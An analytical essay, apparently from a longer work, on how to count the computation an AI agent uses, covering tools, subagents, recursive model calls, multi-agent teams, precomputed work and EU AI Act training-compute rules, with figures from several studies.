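The 38% saving covers only the model's work. The container that runs the script adds some processing, so a task could use much less of a customer's token budget while the total computing outside the model went up. In these two tests, the extra code only changed where the sorting and filtering took place and didn't make the agent more capable.

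Scores did improve on web research. When Anthropic added programmatic calling to basic search tools, performance on two benchmarks of multi-step research, BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, rose by an average of 11% while input tokens fell by 24%. Both versions of the agent could search the web, so web access alone can't explain the gain.

### More memory for the same agent

*Quantifying Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evals*, published by Anthropic in February 2026, describes an experiment that varied only the container's resources and kept the model and its tools the same. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, which recommends an amount of memory and processor capacity for each task, under six settings, from strict enforcement of those amounts to no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than under strict enforcement, and the probability of a difference that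 large arising by chance was below 1%.

Strict limits cause runs to fail because of the short bursts that Zheng and colleagues measured. If a container may never exceed its recommended memory, the system can kill it over a one-second spike, ending the run with an error that has little to do with the model's ability. Such infrastructure errors ended 5.8% of runs under strict limits, 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and 0.5% with no limit.

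The drop in those errors explains only part of the 6-point rise in success, although errors fell by almost as much, 5.3 points. Between strict limits and three times the resources, errors fell by 3.7 points, but success changed little more than chance would produce, so many of the runs that crashed would apparently have failed anyway. From there to unlimited resources, errors fell by only another 1.6 points, while success rose by almost 4. Even if every run rescued in that second step had succeeded, more than 2 points would remain. These must come from runs that did not crash under the tighter limit but solved the problem only with more resources. ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026) summarises the result in the same way, with stability improving up to three times the recommended resources and new solutions appearing beyond that.

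In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model to data, some language models begin by installing Python's large standard packages for data analysis. This works when the container has plenty of memory, but when it has little, it runs out during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in functions, which takes far less memory. A memory limit can therefore change which language model looks better as well as how well each one does.

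Six points is a large difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where fifth and thirteenth place on the leaderboard were only 5 points apart, at 67% and 62%, according to the LessWrong post *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, where scores rose by only about 1.5 points when Anthropic gave agents up to five times the usual memory. This is roughly what one would expect, because fixing a bug in an existing project seldom requires heavy computation.

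Terminal-Bench responded in version 4.0 by giving agents more resources and time. It used Anthropic's method of running the tasks with far more resources than necessary and then setting limits high enough not to affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Any change to an agent's resources counts as a new major version of the benchmark, so everyone has to run their agents again. According to Terminal-Bench, most of the remaining errors are model refusals and answers that exceed the output token limit.

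That makes scores easier to compare, but it also changes what they measure. Under version 4.0, a score reflects what a model can do in eight hours with almost no limit on local computing. The leaderboard doesn't show what the same model could do on a small machine, or under a limit on work done outside the model.

### Information, software or computation

Developers often publish a model's score on one benchmark both with and without tools, but the difference can include more than the value of outside computation. Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro, a November 2025 model that newer ones have since overtaken, scored 37.5% by itself on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, and 45.8% with web search and code execution. That 8.3-point gain mixes two kinds of help. A search can find a fact that the model never learned, while a program can carry out a calculation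 that would be long or error-prone in text. The two scores aren't enough to work out how much each contributed.

Competition mathematics gives a cleaner comparison, because code alone adds no facts about the problems. On the 2025 AIME, Gemini 3 Pro rose from 95% without tools to 100% with code execution. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, rose from 87% to 100% with Python. Here the gain does come from running programs, but both models already scored high without tools and reached the maximum with them, so the test can't measure how much more the programs could have helped.

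Even without the internet, a code interpreter gives an agent existing software as well as computing power. Its libraries contain decades of other people's programming, such as tested routines for statistics, algebra and optimisation. An agent that calls one of these routines doesn't have to devise the method, and the calculation may take a millisecond. The agents that tried to install data-analysis packages on Terminal-Bench needed the extra memory largely to install existing software. Part of the apparent benefit of computing resources in Anthropic's experiment therefore comes from access to that software.

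Differences in token use also make it harder to tell how much the tools' computing adds. An agent with tools goes through more rounds than a model that answers directly and may well read and write many more tokens, so if its score is higher, some of the improvement may come from the longer reasoning. In the web research result, by contrast, the agent with scripts read 24% fewer tokens. It may have done better because the scripts removed irrelevant text that would have distracted the model, regardless of how much calculation they did.

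An experiment could separate these effects by giving one model the same token allowance under four conditions: no tools, search only, a code interpreter without internet access, and both together. A fifth condition, an interpreter without its libraries, would show how much of the benefit comes from ready-made software. Keeping the tools fixed and varying only how long each program may run would then isolate the effect of computation itself. Of these studies, Anthropic's memory experiment comes closest to that last step. It found gains of a few points on one benchmark and between one and two points on another.

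## What happens to the count when an agent calls other models or copies of itself?

Access to another language model can improve an agent's results far more than extra memory did in Anthropic's experiment, while adding little to the agent's own token count. In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion parameters as an orchestrator, which divides a task and assigns the parts to other models or tools. It could call web search, local document search, a code interpreter and several larger models, including OpenAI's GPT-5. It scored 37.1% on the text questions of Humanity's Last Exam, while GPT-5 with search and code scored 35.1%. Newer models have since beaten both scores, but the comparison shows how misleading it can be to meter only one model.

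### A small model in charge of larger ones

The orchestrator started out as Qwen3-8B, the open model that Lin and Xu used in their experiments. On each turn it reasons in text, calls a tool and reads the reply, for up to 50 turns. During training, a wrong final answer earned a reward of zero. A right answer earned

reward = sum of (weight × rescaled quantity),

where the quantities are correctness, dollar cost and clock time (both with a minus sign), and the number of calls to each tool. The training program rescaled each quantity to between 0 and 1 across a batch of attempts, and the weights expressed a user's preferences. The dollar cost covered the input and output tokens of every model involved, at public prices. In training, then, the orchestrator paid for its helpers' work as well as its own.

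| Model in charge | What it could call | Humanity's Last Exam | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | nothing | 3.2% | 0.2 cents |
| Qwen3-8B | search and code | 4.7% | 1.3 cents |
| Qwen3-8B | search, code and other models | 30.6% | 27.6 cents |
| Trained orchestrator | search, code and other models | 37.1% | 9.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | search and code | 35.1% | 30.2 cents |
| GPT-5 | search, code and other models | 21.2% | 17.8 cents |

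The costs are averages over this exam and FRAMES, a set of questions that each need several Wikipedia articles. Most of the small model's improvement came from the other models, which raised its score by 26 points before any training. Training then added 6.5 points and cut the cost by two thirds.

Su and colleagues averaged the number of calls per task over the exam, FRAMES and the customer-service simulation τ²-bench. The trained orchestrator made 1.6 calls per task to GPT-5, 1.7 to the cheaper GPT-5-mini and 1.3 to the open model Qwen3-32B. Before training, the same small model made 6.0 calls per task to GPT-5. On τ²-bench, the trained orchestrator used GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps and scored 80.2%, compared with 77.7% when GPT-5 handled every step itself.

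The cost of the orchestrator's own text can be roughly estimated from the untrained model with only search and code, which cost 1.3 cents per question. If the trained model's own text costs about as much, a meter on the orchestrator alone would show one seventh of the real 9.2 cents, and an 8-billion-parameter model would seem to have beaten GPT-5 at less than a twentieth of the price. The meter would also show about the same cost for a system that scores 4.7% and one that scores 30.6%, so a limit on the orchestrator's tokens would be a very poor indicator of what the system can do.

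Changing the helper models changes the result even when the metered model stays the same. When Su and colleagues replaced GPT-5 and the other helpers with models the orchestrator had not used in training, such as Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o, the orchestrator's exam score fell to 22.0% and its cost rose to 34.8 cents. Access to helpers can also hurt performance. GPT-5 did much worse when it could call other models, because it passed most of the work to GPT-5-mini.

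### Programs that call models

An orchestrator's own token count grows at least a little with every request it writes to another model, but it need not grow with each call when a program makes the calls. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a system that stores the user's prompt as a variable in a Python session instead of giving it to the model. The top-level model, called the root, first sees only the prompt's length, a short extract and instructions for reaching the rest. It then writes code that splits the prompt into pieces and calls a language model on each piece, possibly in a loop. The results stay in variables, and the root reads only a shortened version of whatever the code prints. With deeper recursion, the called models get their own Python sessions and can make further calls.

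This is the ten-million-step loop from earlier with a model call inside it. Suppose the prompt is a list of 1,000 entries and the question requires comparing every pair. Two nested loops, written in a few dozen tokens of code, make 499,500 calls. At 200 tokens per call, the helpers process about 100 million tokens. The computer running the loop mostly waits for replies, so a limit on its processor time would hardly restrict the work either. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the root's context holds K tokens and each turn adds c, the root gets at most K/c turns. However, each turn can launch any number of calls.

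In the original paper, recursion raised GPT-5's score from 44.0 to 56.5 on OOLONG, a test in which the answer depends on nearly every line of a long text. A later revision gives separate results for each recursion depth, with GPT-5 as the root model and GPT-5-mini answering the calls.

| Set-up | Score | Average cost | Standard deviation of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | $0.14 | $0.02 |
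| Code, but no calls to models | 36.0 | $0.37 | $0.42 |
| One level of calls | 56.0 | $0.43 | $0.85 |
| Two levels | 56.5 | $1.10 | $3.25 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | $0.51 | $0.54 |

The row without calls shows what the code does without the helpers. On OOLONG, code alone made GPT-5 worse, so the whole gain came from the calls to GPT-5-mini. On a search through 1,000 documents, which together are far too long for GPT-5 to read at once, code alone already reached 88.0, and one level of calls added only 3.3 points. The differences between one, two and three levels on OOLONG are too small to mean much, since the test has 50 questions, each worth two points.

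The last column matters more for budgets. The median run with calls cost less than the median run of GPT-5 alone, but a few runs in which the model had trouble finding an answer cost so much that they pulled the average above it. Zhang and colleagues list "exploding sub-call costs" among the problems they leave for future work.

A March 2026 reproduction, *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026), ran the same software with two open models and got less favourable results. On OOLONG, Kimi K2 fell from 86.6 alone to 60.0 with one level of calls and 55.0 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 went from 0.0 to 42.1 and then 33.7, but it scored zero alone because it had found answers and written them in the wrong format. Some of Kimi's failures were also formatting errors, such as returning a line of Python instead of the answer. Wang used only 20 questions per condition and ran each once. The texts were also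 shorter, at most 65,536 tokens against 131,000 in the original test, so a model that reads long texts well had less need of help. I don't think the two papers contradict each other.

The token count can also be a poor guide to running time. In Wang's timings of a simple search for one phrase, DeepSeek alone took 3.6 seconds. With one level of calls, it took 89.3 seconds and used 25,200 tokens. Adding a second level nearly quadrupled the time to 344.5 seconds, while total tokens fell to 20,100.

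### The arithmetic of copies

Suppose that every instance of a model gets a fresh budget of B tokens and may start b more instances, down to depth d. The original instance is at depth 0. There are b instances at depth 1, b² at depth 2, and so on, so the most they can spend together is

B(1 + b + b² + … + b^d) = B(b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

With five copies per instance and two levels below the original, the total is 31B. A budget of 100,000 tokens therefore permits 3.1 million. The original instance accounts for about 3% of that, and the 25 copies at the bottom for about 81%. One more level raises the total to 156B, and ten copies per instance over three levels would give 1,111B. (If each instance starts only one more, the formula divides by zero, and the total is simply (d + 1)B.)

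These figures are maximums, since few instances would use their whole budget. But a limit is meant to set a maximum, and here a task can use 31 times the limit for one instance while every instance stays within its own. Without a limit on depth, the total has no maximum. A limit on depth alone isn't enough either. If starting a copy takes 200 tokens, an instance with 100,000 can start 500, and a program with a loop can start any number. The total grows because each copy gets a new budget, and it couldn't exceed the original budget if the copies had to share it. A time limit on the task is a weak substitute, because copies on the same level can run at the same time.

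The average token count per agent can fall even as the total rises. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of agents built web applications. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew, reaching a minimum at about eight agents, while total tokens rose throughout.

### What extra agents add once their tokens count

Anthropic's account of its research system, published in June 2025, is the best-known argument for using many agents. A lead agent plans a search and starts subagents that look into different parts of the question in parallel. In Anthropic's internal tests, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%, according to ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude*.

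The team also used many more tokens. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* puts typical use at about 4 times that of a chat for single agents and 15 times for multi-agent systems, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude research agent* reports that the number of tokens explained about 80% of the differences in performance. This makes the 90.2% a poor measure of what teamwork adds, although the correlation doesn't prove that a single agent would have caught up with four times the tokens. The choice of model also mattered, since moving from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling Sonnet 3.7's token budget did.

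*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that moves nearly all of the work out of the main agent. An orchestrator creates subagents while the task is running and picks a model and tools for each from a fixed pool. It is not allowed to use tools or answer the question itself, and the software hides part of the task from it. With GPT-5.4 as orchestrator, the system averaged 50.5 over eight kinds of task, while the best pool model working alone averaged 24.4. The orchestrator still mattered a great deal, since the average was only 25.2 when the small model Qwen3-30B managed the same pool.

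Gao and colleagues did not equalise spending or test GPT-5.4 alone, so we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the stronger planner and how much from the extra computation. Higher spending went with better results on mathematics and on downloading batches of files. On five of the other tasks, including web search and writing long texts, it often came with no improvement.

Measuring what a team adds apart from extra computation requires holding the computation fixed. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave one agent and five kinds of team the same total budget of thinking tokens to answer questions that required chaining several facts together. In the sequential team, each member works on one step and passes a message to the next. In the debate team, two members answer and then criticise each other. The table gives average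 accuracy over four models and two sets of questions.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One agent | Sequential team | Debate team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The single agent did best or about as well as the best team at every allowance except the smallest, 100 tokens, which is too small for useful reasoning. At 10,000 tokens, its lead over the better teams had almost disappeared. The allowance excluded prompts and final answers, which may explain the result at 100 tokens, because each team member's answer gave the team more written work that didn't count. The comparison also set equal limits without equalising actual use. With a limit of 1,000, Gemini 2.5 Flash typically wrote about half as many thinking tokens alone as it did in the sequential team, which if anything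 makes the single agent's result more impressive.

Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, used stricter accounting on τ²-bench. Their multi-agent team had an orchestrator that talked to the customer, an agent that worked with the database and an adviser on company policy, all built from the same model. Every token these agents wrote, including hidden reasoning and messages to each other, counted toward one limit per conversation. They set this limit generously, at four times the number of tokens that was enough for three quarters of the single agent's conversations.

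The team still did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and domain that passed the technical checks, and tied in the other. The average loss was about 28 percentage points, mostly from conversations in which the team ran out of tokens. Yang and Shi then removed the limit for the three combinations where the single agent was weakest. The team tied twice and lost once, using 2.6 to 5.5 times the single agent's typical tokens.

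Part of the loss comes from a flaw in this team. The orchestrator did not have the definitions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out exactly as written only about a quarter of its orders to change records. A correction raised that share to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not repeat the main experiment with it. Their results are therefore strong evidence that a badly informed orchestrator wastes tokens, but weaker evidence against teams of agents in general.

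Yang and Shi equalised only the tokens that the single agent and the team wrote. In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so a limit on all tokens would mostly have penalised the team for sending similar prompts to several agents. The team's dollar cost, which includes the tokens read, was 1.4 to 3.1 times the single agent's.

*AgentBalance* (2025) builds teams from different models, choosing the models before deciding how to connect them, and compares team designs at equal token cost. At the tightest budget on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, its design scored 71.9, against 61.8 for an earlier one. As with the small orchestrator, which models are used as helpers can matter more than how many there are.

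### Why some tasks divide well and others don't

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison, tested a single agent and four team designs on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations. On financial analysis, a team with a central coordinator raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%, a relative gain of 80.8%. On PlanCraft, which tests planning in the game Minecraft, every team scored 39% to 70% lower than the single agent. The average change across all benchmarks and team designs was close to zero.

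Kim and colleagues gave the teams and the single agent the same maximum number of rounds and describe the computation as matched, but actual use differed. Yang and Shi point out that the centrally coordinated teams took 27.7 turns on average, while the single agent took 7.2. Some of the teams' gain in finance may therefore come from extra work. Extra work can't explain the whole pattern, though, because the teams also took more turns on the planning tasks and still did worse than the single agent.

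In the recorded PlanCraft runs, a single agent builds a wall from the stone diorite by looking up the recipe, moving six blocks into the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The team split this work, assigning the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can already see the inventory, so the first two agents added messages but no progress. In the finance task, by contrast, one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effect on operations. None needed the others' results before starting, and the coordinator could combine three short reports at the end.

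Dividing a task can also save tokens. Suppose an agent reads five reports of 20,000 tokens each, one per request. Since each request resends the earlier text, a single agent processes 20,000 tokens, then 40,000, and so on up to 100,000, for a total of 300,000. If five subagents read one report each, together they process 100,000 tokens, plus their instructions and summaries. Caching lowers the price of the repeated text but doesn't make it free. If understanding the fifth report depends on details from the other four, the fifth subagent needs those details too, which reduces or eliminates the saving.

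Tran and Kiela give a mathematical reason why dividing the work can lose information. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything the single agent can read, and M the messages that a team derives from C. The data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, then gives

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. An ideal reader of C could always write the messages itself and continue from there, so it can do at least as well as an ideal reader of M.

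The inequality assumes that the reader is ideal and that M comes from C. Real models are not ideal readers, and may use a long or confusing text badly. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, the sequential team beat the single agent, although it had lost when they replaced 30%. The inequality also stops applying if M contains facts that the single agent never saw, which can happen when subagents together read more than one context can hold. The programmer Simon Willison considers this extra capacity the key benefit of Anthropic's research system, where each subagent had its own context of up to 200,000 tokens.

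Separate contexts may also help by hiding earlier working from the model. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on problems made of nested smaller problems. One model saw all the working so far, while the other solved each part in a fresh context and passed back only the answer. On problems like those in training, the model that saw everything caught up once it had enough examples. When the working was only modestly longer than in training, its accuracy collapsed, while the model with separate contexts remained accurate. A model that sees all the working can learn shortcuts, such as copying an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer in the training problems. The benefit of separate contexts here doesn't depend on using more tokens.

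Average token counts for single agents and teams are hard to compare unless both did the same work, because token use depends so much on the task. In the *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), single agents used nearly twice as many tokens as teams, but they had different tasks. The single agents' tasks included decisions about maintenance work orders, which took an average of 244,000 input tokens each, while the teams' tasks took 63,000.

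## Which outside work should be charged to a task?

A budget that includes subagents' tokens still leaves out every program the agents run, and anyone who widens it further has to decide where to stop. People and programs built the vulnerability database behind `npm audit` over many years for all its users, and hardly anyone would charge all of that work to one security audit. A narrower rule has to exclude some work, either because a program did it rather than an AI model or because somebody did it earlier or for another purpose, and people disagree about both reasons.

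### Ordinary programs and AI models

One view is that only computation by AI models needs a limit, because a database query or a calculator follows a fixed procedure and adds no judgement. The model still has to decide what to ask and what to do with the answer. The opposing view is that if a cap is meant to limit what a system can do, it must cover anything that makes the system more able, whether or not it involves a neural network. Each view has problems with particular tools.

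Sorting a list of a million entries takes about 20 million comparisons, while a model with 8 billion parameters does 16 billion operations for a single token, so the sort would use almost none of a computation budget. It still makes the agent more capable, because a model working in text would have to write out the whole list, which takes at least a million tokens. But charging for the sort would be pointless, since no realistic budget is small enough to prevent it. Denying an agent this ability would require removing the tool.

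A chess engine is harder to dismiss as a calculator, because it searches millions of positions and picks a move, which is judgement in the ordinary sense. Until 2020, Stockfish, the best-known open engine, evaluated positions with hand-written rules. That year its developers added a small neural network to help evaluate them. A budget that charged only for AI would have exempted the old version and charged for the new one, though an agent would use both in the same way. Web search has the same problem, because search companies use neural networks to rank pages. To apply an AI-only rule, somebody would have to look inside every service the agent contacts.

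Search of this kind can also use far more computation than the model it helps. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), an outside study for the European Commission, gives figures for AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. During training, it used 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOPs to find each move, 540 times the 10¹¹ it used to learn from that move. The search repeatedly ran AlphaGo Zero's own network, which again makes it hard to separate ordinary computation from AI.

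A theorem prover may be a proof checker, which confirms that each step of a finished proof follows from earlier ones, or an automatic prover, which looks for the proof itself and can run for days. The automatic prover is much like the chess engine. The checker contributes no ideas, but it lets a model guess repeatedly and keep only what passes. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that shows how much checking can help, although in training rather than in a single task. A small model learned to solve programming puzzles from a larger model's solutions. Its score rose from 7.5% to 21.5% when it learned from unchecked solutions, and to 38.2% when a Python interpreter had first checked them.

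Both sides would charge for a call to a stronger model. Leaving out these calls is the most serious of the four omissions because a stronger model, unlike a chess engine, helps with almost anything.

A better test than whether a tool uses a neural network is therefore whether its answer improves with more running time. Chess engines, automatic provers and other models give better answers when they run longer, so a budget can limit how much they add. Sorts, calculators and proof checkers finish quickly and their answers don't improve with extra time, so the decision is whether the agent may use them at all. Tools of any type can also go uncounted if they are small enough. For model training, Erben and colleagues suggest that developers need not track minor operations in detail as long as these together use less than 20% of the total. A similar allowance for tasks would exclude most database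 queries without anyone having to decide whether they involve judgement.

### Valuing a tool by the training it replaces

Someone who wants to charge for ability rather than for work needs a way to measure how much ability a tool adds. Davidson and colleagues proposed one in December 2023, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that developers train a model with C FLOPs and that a tool then raises its score on some test. Let C′ be the number of FLOPs they would have needed to train a model that reaches the same score without the tool. Then

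compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the tool improves the result on that test as much as five times the training computation would. The comparison assumes that developers use the training computation as efficiently as possible in both cases.

Their main example of tool use was Toolformer, a model with about 6 billion parameters that could call a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much computation to train, so the gain was more than 20. On another set of questions, it beat a model trained with about 7 times as much computation. On translation, it showed no significant improvement despite having a translation system, so the gain was 1.

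Davidson and colleagues wanted a rough way to compare improvements. Their measure would be a poor basis for charging because its values range from 1 to over 20, and nobody could set the charge for a set of tools without knowing the task in advance. They also list the computation needed to run Toolformer as unchanged, which is true only of the model itself. The search engine also used computation, and the question-answering system was another language model. The measure values what outside computation achieves but doesn't show how much was used.

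A gain can also be high because extra training barely improves scores on the test, which makes C′ enormous for even a modest improvement. If no model can do the task without tools, C′ doesn't exist. Davidson and colleagues gave no estimate for many agents because a model that can't run code or store files can't attempt the same work. Agents have since become the normal way to use language models for long tasks, so this gap now covers much of the work that people budget for.

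Later researchers have used the measure mostly to value better training methods, where the old and new versions can both attempt the test. For tools, evaluators now tend to measure the whole system by holding the model fixed and varying its tools or resources, as Anthropic did with memory. They report the difference in success on particular tasks and don't convert it into an equivalent amount of training. Regulators haven't included the conversion in their thresholds either. Erben and colleagues accept that extra computation during use can let a smaller model match a larger one, but they leave it out of the training threshold because it happens after the developer's work is done.

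### Work done before the task began

An agent usually relies on work done before its task began. The task's budget covers reading or running the results of that work, but not producing them. A search, for example, uses an index that a company has already built. A cached answer may have taken 100,000 tokens to produce but take only 200 to read. Agents also save programs and notes for their own later use. Voyager, a 2023 agent that plays Minecraft, writes code for each new skill, keeps it in a library and builds complicated skills by calling simpler ones.

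For lookup tables, there is a formula for how much later work a given amount of preparation saves. Martin Hellman published it in 1980, in *A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*. Suppose a cipher has N possible keys and an attacker expects to see some known message in encrypted form. Without preparation, the attacker may have to try all N keys. Hellman's attacker prepares by encrypting the message with some key, turning the result into another key, encrypting the message with that one, and so on, in long chains. The attacker stores only the first and last key of each chain. When a real encrypted message arrives, the attacker extends a chain from it until it reaches a stored end, then goes back to that chain's beginning and recomputes it to find the key. If the table has M entries and each attack takes T steps, then, apart from constant factors,

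T × M² = N².

DES, the former American standard cipher, has 2⁵⁶ keys, about 7.2 × 10¹⁶. If the number of steps in an attack (T) equals the number of table entries (M), both are about 1.7 × 10¹¹. The attack then takes about 1/400,000 as many steps as trying every key. But building the table takes about as many steps as one full search, so a budget that starts with the attack leaves out nearly all the work. Even if the attacker uses the table 1,000 times, the preparation per attack is still about 400 times the work of the attack itself.

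In complexity theory, advice is an extra string that a Turing machine receives along with its input. Richard Karp and Richard Lipton introduced the idea in 1980. The string may depend on the input's length but not on its content, so it can be prepared in advance and shared by all inputs of the same length. An oracle, by contrast, answers specific questions while the machine is running. Theorists limit the length of the advice but don't count the work of producing it.

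The length of the advice is almost no guide to how much computation produced it. If the input is a row of n ones and the question is whether the nth program in some fixed list ever stops, one bit of advice is enough for each n, because there is only one input of that length. Yet no algorithm can produce all those bits. At the other extreme, 2ⁿ bits of advice can hold a complete table of yes-or-no answers for every string of n bits. In between, advice of moderate length is probably not enough to make the hardest search problems easy. Karp and Lipton proved that if it were, a hierarchy of apparently harder problems would collapse to its second level, which most theorists doubt. In a budget, a limit on the size of an agent's saved notes therefore restricts how many answers they can hold but not how much computation went into each.

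Language models can prepare in the same way. In *Sleep-time Compute*, Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) had models work on a text before anyone asked about it. They split mathematics problems into background and question. The model first saw only the background, inferred what it could and rewrote the text to include its conclusions. It then received the question with the rewritten text. On two sets of problems, models reached the same accuracy with about a fifth as many tokens after the question arrived. Preparation helped most when the question was easy to predict from the background. On the easier set, models that could write at length after the question did slightly better without preparation, perhaps because the prepared text contained distracting material.

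A task budget that starts when the question arrives would record the fivefold saving but not the preparation. Whether the total also falls depends on how many questions share the same background. Lin and colleagues found that the average cost per question was up to 2.5 times lower with ten questions on one background than with a single question. They counted each token written after the question as ten times as expensive as one written in advance, because fast answers need more expensive computing. That weighting may be fair for a company's bill, but not for a limit on computation, since a token takes about the same arithmetic whenever the model writes it.

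### Charging for the lookup or for a share

A budget can charge for stored work in two basic ways. It can count only the extra computation needed to use the work, such as reading a cached answer, or it can also count some of the computation that produced it. If a model spends 20,000 tokens preparing a text and then answers ten questions at 2,000 tokens each instead of 10,000, it uses 40,000 tokens in total.

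| Charging rule | First question | Each later question | Sum over ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost only | 2,000 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| First user pays for the preparation | 22,000 | 2,000 | 40,000 |
| Equal shares | 4,000 | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| Full preparation charged every time | 22,000 | 22,000 | 220,000 |

Charging the full preparation to every question counts the same 20,000 tokens ten times, and the total is 5.5 times the actual work. Charging only the extra tokens each question uses never counts anything twice, but it leaves the preparation uncharged. The other two rules give the correct total but divide it arbitrarily. If every question has a budget of 10,000 tokens and the first is charged for the preparation, it exceeds its budget and the other nine stay well within theirs, though all ten use the same notes. Equal shares require knowing in advance how many questions will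 come. If only four arrive, each should have been charged 7,000 tokens instead of 4,000, but by then the first tasks are over.

With models, shares are harder still to justify, because their contributions differ in quality as well as in number. Erben and colleagues mention UltraFeedback, a training dataset that 17 different models helped to produce, many from companies that don't disclose how much computation they used. Even with complete records, nobody could say how much of a later model's ability came from each of the 17. Erben and colleagues also consider a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOPs, into one. The total is 10²⁶ FLOPs, but they would count only the largest model's 10²⁵, because they see no reason to think the combination has ten times the ability. They admit that a developer could hide computation this way.

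In practice, a search company avoids the argument by setting prices that spread the cost of its index over its customers as it sees fit. For work that the agent's own operator controls, a simpler remedy is to treat preparation as a separate task with its own budget and charge later tasks only for using the result. All the work is then accounted for, and no one has to guess the number of future questions.

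But this leaves a gap in a limit on ability, because a user can build Hellman's table in one task and break the cipher in another. Somebody also has to limit the total across tasks. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper on what companies that rent out computing could do for regulators, proposes estimating all the computation that one customer uses, which gives an upper bound for any single job, known or unknown. The bound is loose for a customer with thousands of small tasks, but it includes preparation on the provider's machines if the measurement goes back far enough.

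### How rules for training computation draw the line

Lawmakers have already had to settle several of these points, though for training models rather than for single tasks. Under the European Union's AI Act, if training a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, the model is treated as potentially posing systemic risk and its provider takes on extra duties. Which computation counts can therefore decide whether a provider near the threshold has those duties. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reports that the rules on AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026.

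Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should, as a general principle, count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. This includes the computation used to generate synthetic data (training material produced by a model), unless the data are publicly accessible. A provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the computation for all 100. The same rule would suit an agent that asks ten subagents for an answer and uses one, because the nine rejected attempts were part of finding that answer.

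The Commission then limits how far back providers must count. They need not include the compute used to train a larger "parent" model whose outputs teach a smaller one (a method called distillation), to train helper models that score answers, or to run failed experiments from which only the researchers learned something. The provider therefore counts the extra compute used to get help from another model, but none of the compute used to create that model.

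Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call the exclusion of teacher models a loophole. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a widely quoted training cost of $6 million. Its developers trained it partly on the outputs of a more powerful model, DeepSeek-R1, but the $6 million excludes R1's training. Casper and colleagues would count teacher models, and they say an earlier draft of the Commission's guidelines did too. They would also count queries that a developer buys from another company, estimating the computation if the seller doesn't publish it.

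They exempt existing resources that anyone can get for free, partly because records of how these were made are often poor and partly because everyone already has the abilities they provide. To stop developers from publishing half-finished models just to exclude them from the count, they suggest that regulators still count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the previous six months. The same rule would work well for agents, where a lookup table that the user's own agent built last week would count toward the task's budget but a public one from years ago would not.

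Erben and colleagues, whose study does not represent the Commission's position, would count less work than the Commission does. They would count work only if it changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on that model's current state. AlphaGo Zero's search would count because its moves were useful mainly for training that version of the program, but generating a synthetic dataset that is just as useful for training other models would not. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the AI Act's preamble, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. For an agent, a similar test would also exempt the tables and notes that save the most work later, because they are reusable.

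The physicist Anthony Aguirre goes furthest in the other direction. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building AI more capable than people, Aguirre (2025) proposes hard limits on computation. He sets out the accounting in the *Appendixes*, where the central idea is the compute causal graph of an output. This is the set of all digital computations, in ordinary programs as well as neural networks, whose results could have changed the output if they had been different. If the input to one computation came from another model, that model's work and training count too, and so on backwards until a human has significantly changed the material.

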